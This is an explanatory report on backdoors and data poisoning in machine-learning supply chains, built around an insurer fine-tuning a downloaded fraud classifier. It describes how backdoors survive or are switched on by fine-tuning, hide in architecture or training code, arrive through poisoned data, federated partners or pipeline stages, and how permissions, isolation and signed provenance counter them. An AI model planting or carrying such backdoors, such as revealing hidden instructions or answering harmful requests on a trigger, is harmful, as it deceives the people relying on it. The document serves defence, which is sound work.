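When the insurer fine-tunes the downloaded model on 50,000 claims, a backdoor left by the publisher may remain. Fine-tuning changes the weights only to reduce errors on those claims. If none of them contains the trigger, nothing in the training directly corrects the model's response to it, and the backdoor weakens only if the changes happen to disturb the weights it depends on.

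Zhan and colleagues analyse this by looking at a single step of fine-tuning. To a first approximation,

B(after) ≈ B(before) − η × (g_b · g_c)

Here B is the model's error in giving the attacker's answer to triggered inputs, so a low B means a strong backdoor, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c describe how the backdoor error and the error on the customer's examples change as each weight changes. Their dot product multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor if this sum is negative, leaves it as it was if the sum is near zero, and strengthens it if the sum is positive. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last by starting with a very low B, or by choosing weights for which the sum is positive.

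They tested this on three versions of Qwen, a family of publicly available language models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The customer first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of software repair, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The attacker had no access to the customer's data. The table gives the attack success rate for an ordinary backdoor and for one the attacker had strengthened before release.

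| Model and backdoor | After fine-tuning, per cent | After reinforcement learning, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, ordinary | 8 | 7 |
| 3 billion, strengthened | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 20 | 20 |
| 7 billion, strengthened | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 7 | 8 |
| 30 billion, strengthened | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the ordinary backdoors, which had all worked every time when the models were delivered. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

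A customer who compared the largest model's test score with the original's would have rejected the version with the ordinary backdoor. On a standard test of software repair, the original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7 per cent. The same comparison would have given no warning about the 7-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor lasted best, because the original version solved none of the tasks.

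The insurer's case, a general language model turned into a classifier, is closer to an experiment in *MetaBackdoor*. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had no backdoor to begin with. A broader study of agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), found that the effect of fine-tuning ranged from erasing the backdoor completely to leaving it fully intact, so a customer can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning has cleaned a model.

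### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Some backdoors do nothing until the customer adapts the model. Write f₀ for the model as delivered and f₁ for the same model after the customer has adapted it. The attacker wants:

- f₀(T(x)) = the answer a clean model would give
- f₁(x) = the right label for x
- f₁(T(x)) = t

To do this, the attacker simulates the customer's adaptation on substitute data and adjusts the weights so that the trigger works after the adaptation but not before it. A customer who tests the model on arrival therefore finds no backdoor behaviour.

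Three studies from 2026 demonstrate such attacks on image models. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) targets customers who use prompt learning, a form of adaptation that takes little compute because it learns a border of pixels to add to every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the attack succeeded 96.9 to 99.2 per cent of the time on small photographs, house numbers and satellite pictures. In a test on a model without a learned border, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 0.10 per cent of the time, the same as in a clean model.

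The backdoored model was also much better at the customer's task. After prompt learning, it reached 91.0 per cent accuracy on the small photographs, compared with 51.6 per cent for a clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer choosing between the two would probably have picked the backdoored one. The only visible drawback was that accuracy on ResNet-50's original task fell from 76.2 to 72.0 per cent.

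The attacker had to know roughly what the customer would use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with pictures of faces and the customer classified photographs of animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79 per cent of the time, but the model classified only 11.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, little better than guessing among ten classes. The attack also depends on the customer following the provider's advice on how to match the model's original classes to the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

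Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Dormant Backdoor* that their attack requires no knowledge of the customer's task. They prepared it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on CLIP, a model that links images and text. The customer fine-tuned CLIP on one of five other collections, including pets, flowers and food. The attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99 per cent afterwards. Seven detection methods that all caught a BadNets-style backdoor failed to detect this one. In most experiments the customer trained only a small set of added weights. In a further test the customer retrained the whole model, and the attack still worked 96.5 per cent of the time.

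Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that the success rates of older attacks of this kind often fall to between 1 and 3 per cent when the customer retrains the whole model. Their own attack reached up to 97 per cent, but the attacker has to anticipate the customer's type of task and collect some suitable data. In one test, the attacker prepared the attack with one collection of satellite images and the customer fine-tuned the model on another. The model then labelled 94.1 per cent of triggered images as "parking lot".

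Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts only images that the trigger moved from another label to the attacker's. By this measure, the success rate for the satellite images dropped to 87.5 per cent. For slides of lymph tissue, which the model labelled either "tumour" or "no tumour", the rate fell from 91.9 to 71.8 per cent. The correction matters most when a model has only two labels, as the insurer's does.

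They did not test *Dormant Backdoor*, so nobody has compared the two attacks directly. The customers in *Dormant Backdoor* trained on 16 images per class. The insurer would train for much longer on its 50,000 claims, which might disturb the backdoor more. All three attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and none of the experiments used a text classifier. Help Net Security reports no record of BadBone in any deployed system.

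Even so, they give the insurer reason to test the model after fine-tuning as well as on arrival. They also give it reason to tell a supplier no more than necessary about the intended use, because a supplier who builds a model to order knows the task, while a hub publisher has to guess it.

### Architecture that retraining leaves in place

A customer could go further and replace every weight, keeping only the publisher's architecture. That removes any backdoor stored in the weights. But if the code that defines the network includes a check for the trigger, the check remains after retraining, because training changes the weights and not the code.

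Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, built such a model. The component they added checks the input for certain common words. When it finds them, it adds large random numbers to the output of one of the network's layers, which scrambles the answer. BERT, a widely used language model, normally identified the emotion in a short text correctly 93 per cent of the time, but only 24 per cent of the time when the trigger words were present. Miah and Bi report that the backdoor survives both fine-tuning and full retraining.

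The attacker in this design cannot choose the answer, but the backdoor might still be useful to a fraudster. On a set of film reviews with two labels, accuracy on triggered inputs fell from 94 to 54 per cent, close to chance. If the insurer's classifier's accuracy fell to a similar level, about half of all fraudulent claims with the trigger would go through. The random numbers make this backdoor easier to notice, however, because the same triggered claim can receive different labels when someone submits it twice.

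More recent architectural backdoors can steer a model's answer. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a hidden component that shifts the model's internal representations in a chosen direction when the trigger appears. In models that handle both images and text, it could promote a brand or change the ranking of search results.

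The customer can avoid all these attacks by taking the architecture from a trusted library and loading only the publisher's weights into it. This is easy for common architectures, but if a model works only with the publisher's own code, the customer has to rewrite that code first.

### Training code that adds its own objective

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious code, as Li and colleagues describe it in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, adds a term to the training objective, which programmers call the loss:

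total loss = w₁ × (error on the customer's examples) + w₂ × (error on triggered copies)

At the insurer, the code would take a batch of real claims that the job had already loaded, copy a few fraudulent ones, add the trigger to the copies and label them "genuine". The model would then learn the main task and the backdoor together. The copies exist only in the computer's memory, so the stored claims never change or leave the insurer's control, and an audit of the data before and after training would find nothing. In Li and colleagues' version, an algorithm also sets the weights w₁ and w₂ during training so that learning the backdoor interferes as little as possible with the main task.

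A backdoor in training code is hard to spot in a review because legitimate training code often combines several kinds of error too. Li and colleagues name three popular machine-learning code collections that all contain multiple loss calculations and complicated architectures. Ordinary software tests don't help much either, since they usually check that the model learns its task, which a backdoored model still does.

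*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues in which, on average, more than 64 per cent of participants admitted to using external code without inspecting it. The true share could be higher, since people may under-report this. Users mainly checked how well the resulting model performed, which a careful attacker avoids changing.

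Running the code on an isolated computer prevents it from sending the claims to anyone, but it can still leak information through the model it trains. Chen and Pattabiraman's malicious code ran in a sealed environment and made the model memorise a set of artificial examples, whose answers recorded which people were in the training data. Someone who knew those examples and could query the finished model identified more than 99 per cent of the training records, while wrongly identifying only one in a thousand records from outside the training data. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, and standard privacy tests detected nothing unusual. A similar attack on the insurer could reveal whether a particular person had made a claim, if the attacker could query the classifier.

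### An intake procedure for the insurer

Siddiq and colleagues advise developers to avoid pickle files, load a fixed version of each model, and use a short security checklist when reviewing code. The insurer can extend that advice to cover backdoors as well as malicious software.

| Step | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
| **Base model** | |
| Demand a named publisher, an exact version and published test scores, and download from the publisher's own account | The publisher is dishonest, or an intruder took over the account before that version appeared |
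| Refuse pickle files and any model that needs custom loading code | The weights contain a backdoor |
| Rebuild the architecture from a standard library, load only the weights, and leave out or replace the chat template | The weights contain a backdoor, or somebody has tampered with the library |
| Choose the fine-tuning method in-house, and test the model both before and after fine-tuning | The tests miss the trigger |
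| **Contractor's code** | |
| Demand readable source code, a list of every library and its version, and a written reason for each term in the loss | The reviewer misses a small change |
| Refuse compiled files, code that downloads anything during the job, and changes that nobody at the insurer has reviewed | A listed library contains malicious code |
| Rebuild the loss calculation, the code that reads the claims and the container image in-house | A member of the data team is dishonest |
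| Run the remaining code without network access or unnecessary credentials | The code alters the model itself |

If the insurer refuses custom loading code, it rules out fewer than 2 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. If the data team must use a model that comes only as a pickle file, it can open the file on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, save the weights in safetensors format, and wipe the machine. It should record the hash of the file it accepts, so that later provenance records refer to the same file.

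Published scores are useful only if the insurer repeats the tests. In the BadBone experiments, the backdoor lowered the score on the original task by about four percentage points, and in Zhan and colleagues' largest model the score fell by far more. An unexplained score well below the published one is a good reason to reject a download, but a model that matches its published score may still have a backdoor.

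The data team's most valuable safeguard against the contractor is to rewrite the loss calculation itself. A classifier with two labels needs only a standard formula that every major library provides, so the data team can write it in a few lines and the contractor has no good reason to object. Code elsewhere could still add copies of claims containing the trigger to a batch before the loss is calculated, so the data team should also write the code that reads the claims and check that the job processes exactly as many examples as it loads.

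These steps deal with most of what a supplier can hide in code and files, but they do much less about the base model's weights, which nobody can review line by line. The insurer could avoid that risk by training a simpler classifier from scratch on its own 50,000 claims. Such a model might catch less fraud, but the data team can measure the difference before deciding whether the downloaded model is worth the risk.

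## Other departments with partial access

If the insurer trained a classifier from scratch, it would no longer rely on the publisher of a base model, but the claims, labels and settings would still come from its own staff. The insurer deliberately gave these people access, and changing a label or overwriting a file is an ordinary part of a claims handler's or engineer's job, so a record of the change wouldn't look suspicious. Departments also share work with little formality. A supplier delivers under a contract, and the customer usually tests the delivery before paying, but a colleague may announce a new version of a dataset in a chat message.

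Privacy rules can also prevent one department from checking another's work. Accident reports contain medical details, so the insurer may have good reason to forbid the data team to read them. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies organisations that train a model together without pooling their data. It describes this arrangement as ideal for a dishonest participant, because the party that assembles the model is not allowed to inspect the others' data.

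The table lists the main kinds of partial access. A feature is a fact about each case that a model uses, such as a car's age.

| Access | What the person can change | What the person usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing or labelling data | Some of the examples or their labels | Training code, settings, the finished model's weights |
| Holding some of the features | One department's facts about every case, both in training and in live use | Labels, other departments' facts |
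| Committing training code | Anything the job does with the data | The data itself |
| Running one stage of the training | The weights in one part of the model | The text that goes in, the answers that come out, the rest of the model |
| Writing to shared storage or the model registry | Files that wait between one step and the next, including the finished model | How colleagues made the files, and when the next job will read them |

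### Supplying a few examples

Data contributors have the least technical access, but the experimental evidence that partial access can be enough to plant a backdoor is clearest for them. Feng and colleagues tested an attack called ShadowPrint on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The attacker altered between 5 and 25 of them, and the trained models gave the attacker's label to nearly 100 per cent of photographs containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within about one percentage point of an untampered model's. The attack also worked when the attacker altered only photographs that already had the desired label, so every label stayed correct and an audit of the labels would have found nothing.

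The attacker needs only a few examples because they prepare the trigger in advance. They use their own model to search for a faint pattern that makes different photographs look alike to a neural network. The victim's model then has much less to learn.

The attacker could see as little as a tenth of the training set and still succeed between 93 and almost 100 per cent of the time. In the hardest version, the attacker knew neither the training data nor the architecture, and prepared the pattern on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time on one CIFAR-10 model and 85.9 per cent on another. This attacker could still get a few altered photographs into the training set, like a department that contributes records to a project it otherwise knows nothing about.

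ShadowPrint was easier to detect on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where one model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 50.8 to about 46 per cent. An owner with a good baseline for the model's accuracy would notice that drop. The attack also depends on blending a pattern into the whole image. When the pattern made up a tenth of the image, the success rate was between 20 and 57 per cent, and it passed 99 per cent only when the pattern made up a fifth. A claims handler could blend a pattern into photographs of dented cars, but not into a typed account of an accident.

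*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for text. It is a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

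The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large datasets harder to poison.

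Souly and colleagues also tested adapting an existing model, as the insurer does. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's public service.

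Anthropic warns in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The doubt about complex behaviour gives the insurer little reassurance, because its attacker only wants the model to answer "genuine". Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

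Anthropic also argues that the result doesn't help attackers much, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data. An internal partner who supplies the data doesn't have this difficulty.

If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the dataset grows, random spot checks become less effective. Suppose that 25 claims out of N have false labels and an auditor reads n claims chosen at random. The chance of reading at least one false label is about

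1 − (1 − n/N)²⁵

If the auditor reads 1,000 of 50,000 claims, this is 40 per cent. If the insurer collects 500,000 claims and the auditor still reads 1,000, it falls to 5 per cent.

Neither ShadowPrint nor the experiments by Souly and colleagues cover a person who can change labels but not the examples. A handler with only this access would need a trigger that already occurs in the files, such as the name of a garage, and could mislabel only the claims that mention it.

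### Holding some of the features

Suppose the insurer's medical assessors hold injury reports that no other department may read. The insurer could still use the reports through vertical federated learning, in which each party keeps its own data about the same customers. The medical department would run a small model on its reports to produce a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each claim, and send these to the data team. The data team would combine the embeddings from all the departments, predict a label and compare it with the true one. It would then send back gradients, which each department would use to improve its own model.

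The medical department never receives the labels. This seems to protect against a backdoor, because an attacker has to connect the trigger with a particular label, but the gradients can give the labels away. In the simplest design, the data team sends one number for each possible label:

- for the true label: predicted probability − 1
- for any other label: predicted probability

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true label's number is negative, which reveals the label. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* describes this leak and an attack on designs that prevent it. The attack requires knowing the label of only one suitable example.

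Bai and colleagues also gave their attacker one example with the desired label. The attacker used the gradients to work out which other examples shared that label, then altered the embeddings it sent for some of them. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average across six datasets. Two of these contained financial records, which resemble an insurer's data more closely than photographs do. The same rate would mean poisoning 500 of the insurer's claims, far more than ShadowPrint needed, but under the privacy rule, other departments could not compare the embeddings with the injury reports.

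The data team has some defences. In the 2020 experiments on feature-partitioned learning, extra trainable layers on the label-holder's side defeated the backdoor in a model that read handwritten digits, but not in one that classified photographs with text tags. Adding random noise to the gradients weakened the surviving backdoor but lowered accuracy. Withholding the smallest gradients also weakened it, without lowering accuracy. Bai and colleagues report that their later attack withstood five defences, so it is risky for a data team to rely on such measures alone.

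A dishonest partner may not need to interfere with the training, because a model of this kind also needs an embedding from every party each time it makes a prediction. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that follows the rules throughout training and records its own embeddings. Once the model is in use, the attacker replaces the true embedding for a chosen case with one typical of the label it wants. Across five datasets, this attack was between 2 and 50 times as effective as three earlier attacks, and it remained effective with 32 partners.

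The partner is misreporting a fact, as a dishonest medical assessor could do on paper. Liu and colleagues call this a backdoor without a trigger, although nobody has planted anything in the model. No inspection of the training or the model would reveal the misreporting, so the insurer would have to compare what the medical department sends for live claims with the reports it holds.

Most of this research concerns separate organisations, such as a bank and an online shop with many of the same customers. Departments of one company can often copy their records into a common database, which gives a dishonest employee simpler options than the attacks studied. The research applies well to a single company only where law or policy keeps the records apart. Even then, the company may be able to authorise one person to inspect both sides, which is harder to arrange between two businesses.

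### Writing code and running one stage

Someone who commits training code can plant a backdoor without seeing the data, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed by altering the training objective. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) considers an insider who can edit the code but cannot copy the data out of the training environment. The insider makes the model memorise training examples and output each one in response to its own trigger. This reveals more than Chen and Pattabiraman's code, which showed only whether a person's record was in the data.

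In one test, Luzon and colleagues hid 5,000 photographs in image classifiers, but accuracy fell by about 9 per cent. They also retrieved thousands of training texts from a language model, with one query per text. An internal chatbot fine-tuned on confidential letters would therefore be a better target than the insurer's classifier, which returns only a payment decision.

Partial access can also mean control of one machine in a training pipeline. When a model is too large for one machine, engineers can use pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among several machines, each passing its results to the next. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested whether an attacker who controls one of these machines can plant a backdoor in the whole model.

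In one experiment, a language model with a billion weights was split into four stages, and the attacker controlled the second. The owner fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attacker saw neither the original text nor the model's answers. But the base model was public, so the attacker could train a backdoored copy in advance, changing only the weights in the second stage. During the real training, the attacker gradually added those changes to the second stage.

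The finished model answered 94 per cent of dangerous requests that included the trigger. A model fine-tuned without any attack answered 20 per cent, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 percentage points. The training error that engineers watch hardly changed. Extra safety training afterwards reduced the success rate only to about 60 per cent. When the attacker added all the changes at once, the same safety training erased the backdoor. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from the company where two of the researchers work, adds that this approach also made the error jump at the start of training, which would have alerted the owner.

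The attacker has to know which base model the owner is using and which layers the second stage contains. An employee would probably know both, but few companies would give each department its own slice of a model. This research addresses projects in which strangers contribute their computers. *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes checks on the numbers passed between stages, presents paying people to contribute their computers as an alternative to training in expensive data centres. The closest equivalent in a company is an administrator of one machine in a training cluster, who may well have easier ways to tamper with the model.

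In a company, a pipeline stage is usually a step such as cleaning the data or converting its format. Whoever runs that step can alter every example that passes through it, so the poisoning experiments are a better guide to the risk than the work on pipeline parallelism.

### Writing to shared storage

Many teams keep their data and models in a storage bucket, a cloud folder that both people and training jobs can use. Anyone with write access can change the prepared data after the data team has checked it and before the job reads it. They don't need permission to label claims or edit code, and the results of the earlier checks will still show no problems.

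A single employee with write access to the model registry has even more power. They can copy the approved model, add a backdoor on another computer and save the result under the original name. Editing a finished model requires no training data, so even someone who has never seen a claim could do this. The employee has much the same power over the delivered file as a dishonest training provider.

The real-world evidence on storage comes from security flaws. In Unit 42's attack on Vertex AI, the outsider only needed to control the storage location where the victim's upload would arrive. An employee may already have that control. If several people use the same service account, the storage log records the account's name but doesn't show which of them replaced the file.

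### The ByteDance intern

In one documented case, an insider disrupted training but did not plant a backdoor. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed on 19 October 2024 that an intern had interfered with one of its model training projects. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that he used malicious code and that the project belonged to his own team. According to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, this was the commercialisation technology team, which handles advertising technology. ByteDance had dismissed him in August.

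The size of the damage is disputed. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts it at 10 million dollars in its headline. ByteDance said that claims of losses in the millions were exaggerated, as was a rumour that the incident had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors. According to TechNode (2024), the company also said that its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected and that the intern had never worked in its AI Lab.

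ByteDance then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes both the lawsuit against an intern and the amount as unusual. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that he tampered with the code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

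None of these reports mentions a backdoor. By the company's account, this was sabotage, which colleagues tend to notice because the training goes wrong. Even so, the alleged tampering took place over two months, and a backdoor would have given the team less reason to investigate. The case also shows that an insider's motive can be a quarrel over shared machines, which a company would not discover by checking employees' finances or criminal records.

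### From the claims department to deployment

This example is imaginary, but most of its steps are routine. A claims handler at an insurer has agreed with a garage owner to get false claims paid. Handlers type up the accounts that customers give by telephone, so this handler can add a phrase to an account as well as change its label. The insurer is preparing 50,000 old claims for training and 2,000 for testing.

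| Step | What happens | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The handler corrects 600 old claims. In 25 fraudulent ones that name the garage, the handler adds the phrase and changes the label to "genuine". | A second handler reviews every change from "fraudulent" to "genuine". |
| Export | A colleague saves the claims as a spreadsheet in a folder where both departments can write. | Somebody records who changed each claim and locks the file. |
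| Receipt | The data team counts the rows and looks for empty cells. A privacy rule forbids it to read the accounts. | Somebody with permission compares a sample of the accounts with the telephone recordings. |
| Cleaning | A filter in the training code lists 310 doubtful labels, including 19 of the 25 false ones. The data team asks the claims department to confirm them, and the list goes to the same handler. | Somebody who did not label the claims decides whether the labels are right. |
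| Testing | The data team picks the 2,000 test claims at random from the same spreadsheet. The model labels 94 per cent correctly and passes. | The test includes claims that the handler had no chance to edit. |
| Registration | The data team saves the model in the registry as "latest", replacing the previous one. | A second person confirms that this is the file the data team tested. |
| Deployment | The digital department loads "latest". Investigators see only the claims that the model labels fraudulent. | Investigators also read a random sample of the claims that the model labels genuine. |

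Only the handler acts dishonestly. The data team obeys the privacy rule and comes closest to stopping the attack when it asks about the doubtful labels, but this fails because the question goes back to the handler who changed them. Another handler could have reviewed the whole list in about ten hours, at two minutes a claim. Separation of duties and signed handovers would make such a review a routine part of the process.

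The test is almost useless for detecting the backdoor. On average, about one of the 25 altered claims ends up among the 2,000 test claims, and because its label is false, the model is marked correct for calling it genuine. A test set from another source would fix that scoring error but would still miss the backdoor unless it included fraudulent claims with the phrase.

It is uncertain whether 25 claims would be enough to plant this backdoor. ShadowPrint worked with 5 examples, but only with a carefully prepared pattern in photographs, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to make models write gibberish. The handler could alter more of the 600 claims, but a second reader would then be more likely to notice.

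The last check in the table can also catch the fraud once the model is in service. If the garage submits 40 false claims in a year and the investigators read a random 1 per cent of the claims that the insurer pays without review, they have about a 33 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 40. This check requires no knowledge of the trigger and works equally well whether the handler, the contractor or the cloud platform planted the backdoor.

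## Restricting access and recording where each component came from

The insurer could have blocked several steps of the handler's fraud by changing permissions. Accounts come first because the later controls all depend on knowing who did what.

### A separate identity for each job

On a cloud platform, every person and automated job acts under an identity, which is an account with a list of permissions. When several people and jobs share an identity, it needs every permission that any of them needs. The insurer should give each stage its own identity with only the permissions that stage needs.

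| Identity | Can read | Can write | Route this closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Claims system | New dataset versions | A colleague edits the data after a second handler has checked it |
| Preparation | Approved dataset | Prepared dataset | The cleaning step alters the original claims |
| Training | Prepared data, reviewed code, base model | One output folder | Training code overwrites stored data or an approved model |
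| Testing | Trained model, held-back claims | Test report | Somebody swaps the model during testing |
| Release | Trained model, test report | Model registry | An employee saves an altered model under the approved name |
| Live service | Model registry | Its own log | An intruder in the service replaces the stored model |

People need similar limits. Whoever labels claims shouldn't approve the dataset, and whoever starts training shouldn't approve the release. A small team may not have enough people to separate every step, but it should at least separate these two pairs of tasks.

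### Default permissions

Amazon's SageMaker runs each training job under an execution role, an identity whose permissions the customer chooses. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that if the customer creates the role in the web console, AWS attaches a broad policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. The policy lets a job read, overwrite and delete files in any storage bucket with "sagemaker" in its name. If a customer keeps claims, code and approved models in such buckets, every job with this role can change all of them. AWS's *IAM for SageMaker training plans* describes the policy as mainly for experimentation and recommends against using it in production.

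Google's equivalent is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). Unless the customer chooses another identity, all training jobs in a project run under the same one, according to Google Cloud's documentation. The list of roles in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* suggests that this default identity can change and delete stored files and upload models. Google warns on the same page that its ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a user needs. The administrator role, for example, can change datasets, start training, upload a model and deploy it.

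| Setting | Default | What the customer should configure |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker: permissions of a job | The broad policy, for roles created in the console | A role that names the exact folders and container images |
| SageMaker: internet access during training | On | Network isolation |
| Google: identity of a training job | One for the whole project | A separate service account for each kind of job |
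| Google: identity that fetches container images | The platform's default account, even if the job has its own | Strict limits on who can add images |
| Google: identity of the live service | An account that can read the model's files | A custom account only if the service needs more |

Google allows 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, more than enough for the insurer's six stages. The customer can also require a custom account for work on a particular resource, according to Google Cloud's reference documentation. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning has similar controls. A customer can attach a separate identity to the machines that run a job and restrict their outgoing traffic to approved destinations, but must configure both controls.

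Even AWS's narrower example policies for data-processing and tuning jobs allow both reading and writing on the input file, so a job could overwrite its input data. The insurer should give these jobs read-only access to the input and write-only access to the output folder.

A second gap involves PassRole, the permission to choose which role a new job runs under. Even the tightened version of AWS's example policy for notebooks, the interactive workspaces where data scientists write code, lets the user pass any role to SageMaker. If the insurer's release step also runs on SageMaker, a data scientist who can't write to the registry could start a job under the release role and have the job write to it. The insurer should list which roles each person may pass.

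### Reviewed code, fixed versions and no internet

A second person should review every change to the training code, settings and container image before a job can use it. The reviewer also needs to know what the change does to the data. If the job had listed the claims that the contractor's loosened filter let through, the reviewer would have seen the mislabelled ones.

The job should then load exactly what the reviewer approved. A name such as "latest" can refer to one container image during the review and another when the job starts. The insurer should specify the dataset, code, base model and container image by hash so that nobody can swap a component between the review and the job.

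SageMaker's training containers can reach the internet unless the customer turns on network isolation. According to *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*, in AWS's China documentation, an isolated container can't contact any outside service, including Amazon's own storage, and holds no Amazon credentials. SageMaker itself fetches the data and saves the model, working outside the container. The contractor's code therefore can't download poisoned examples during the job or overwrite files elsewhere in storage. It can still add a backdoor to the model by copying training examples in memory, adding a trigger to the copies and training on them.

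AWS enforces isolation only for jobs that use products from its marketplace. For other jobs, customers can instead use a private network with restricted internet access, but AWS warns that they may configure it wrongly. Two of its ready-made containers, including the one for reinforcement learning, don't support isolation because they need direct access to storage.

### One way into the model registry

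The registry should accept models only from the release job, after someone who did not train the model has approved the test report. It should give each model a permanent version number and never overwrite an earlier version. The digital department would then deploy a specific version, and nobody could change the live model by saving a file.

Broad default permissions can also undermine this arrangement. According to AWS, a ready-made policy for SageMaker jobs, AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, allows the same job to read training data and publish model packages. A training job with this policy could put its own output in the registry before that output has been tested.

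### Following one model file

Permissions limit who can change a file, but they can be set incorrectly, and an intruder can steal an identity that has access. Signatures and provenance records let the insurer detect a change that permissions failed to prevent.

To sign a file, a person or job computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature for that hash. A provenance record is a signed list of a step's inputs and outputs. H(x) denotes the hash of x. Suppose the insurer is about to release version 7 of its classifier.

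1. A second handler approves the 50,000 claims. The export job computes D = H(dataset) and signs record R₁, which contains D and the names of the people who approved it.
2. The preparation job checks the dataset against D, computes P = H(prepared data) and signs R₂, which contains H(R₁), P and the hash of the cleaning code.
3. The training job checks the data it loads against P. When it finishes, it computes M = H(model) and signs R₃, which contains H(R₂), M, the settings and the hashes of the training code, container image and base model.
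4. The test job checks that it has received the file with hash M. It signs R₄, which contains H(R₃), M, the hash of the test claims and the results.
5. After a second person approves the results, the release job signs R₅, which contains H(R₄), M and the version number.
6. Before loading the model, the live server computes the file's hash and compares it with M in R₅. It also checks all five signatures and follows the hashes back to D.

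Each record contains the hash of the one before it. Without that hash, somebody could pair a genuine training record for one model with a genuine test report for another.

| Substitution | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits a claim after approval | The dataset no longer matches D in R₁ |
| Somebody edits the prepared data | The data no longer match P in R₂ |
| The contractor replaces a library in the container | The container hash in R₃ differs from the approved one |
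| The data team starts from another base model | The base-model hash in R₃ differs from the approved one |
| Somebody edits the weights between training and testing | The file no longer matches M in R₃ |
| Somebody attaches another model's test report | M in R₄ differs from M in R₃ |
| Somebody replaces the file in the registry | The server computes a hash other than M |
| Somebody brings back version 6 | Its hashes and signatures are all valid, so only the version number reveals it |

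These checks depend on who controls the keys. If the data team held the training key, a member could train a model on other claims and sign a record containing the approved P. The key should belong to the training job, and nobody on the team should be able to use it directly.

*Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, describes a way to sign models without storing a long-lived key. The training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then adds the signature and certificate to a public log, so a rogue insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name. The log helps only if somebody reads it and knows which releases to expect.

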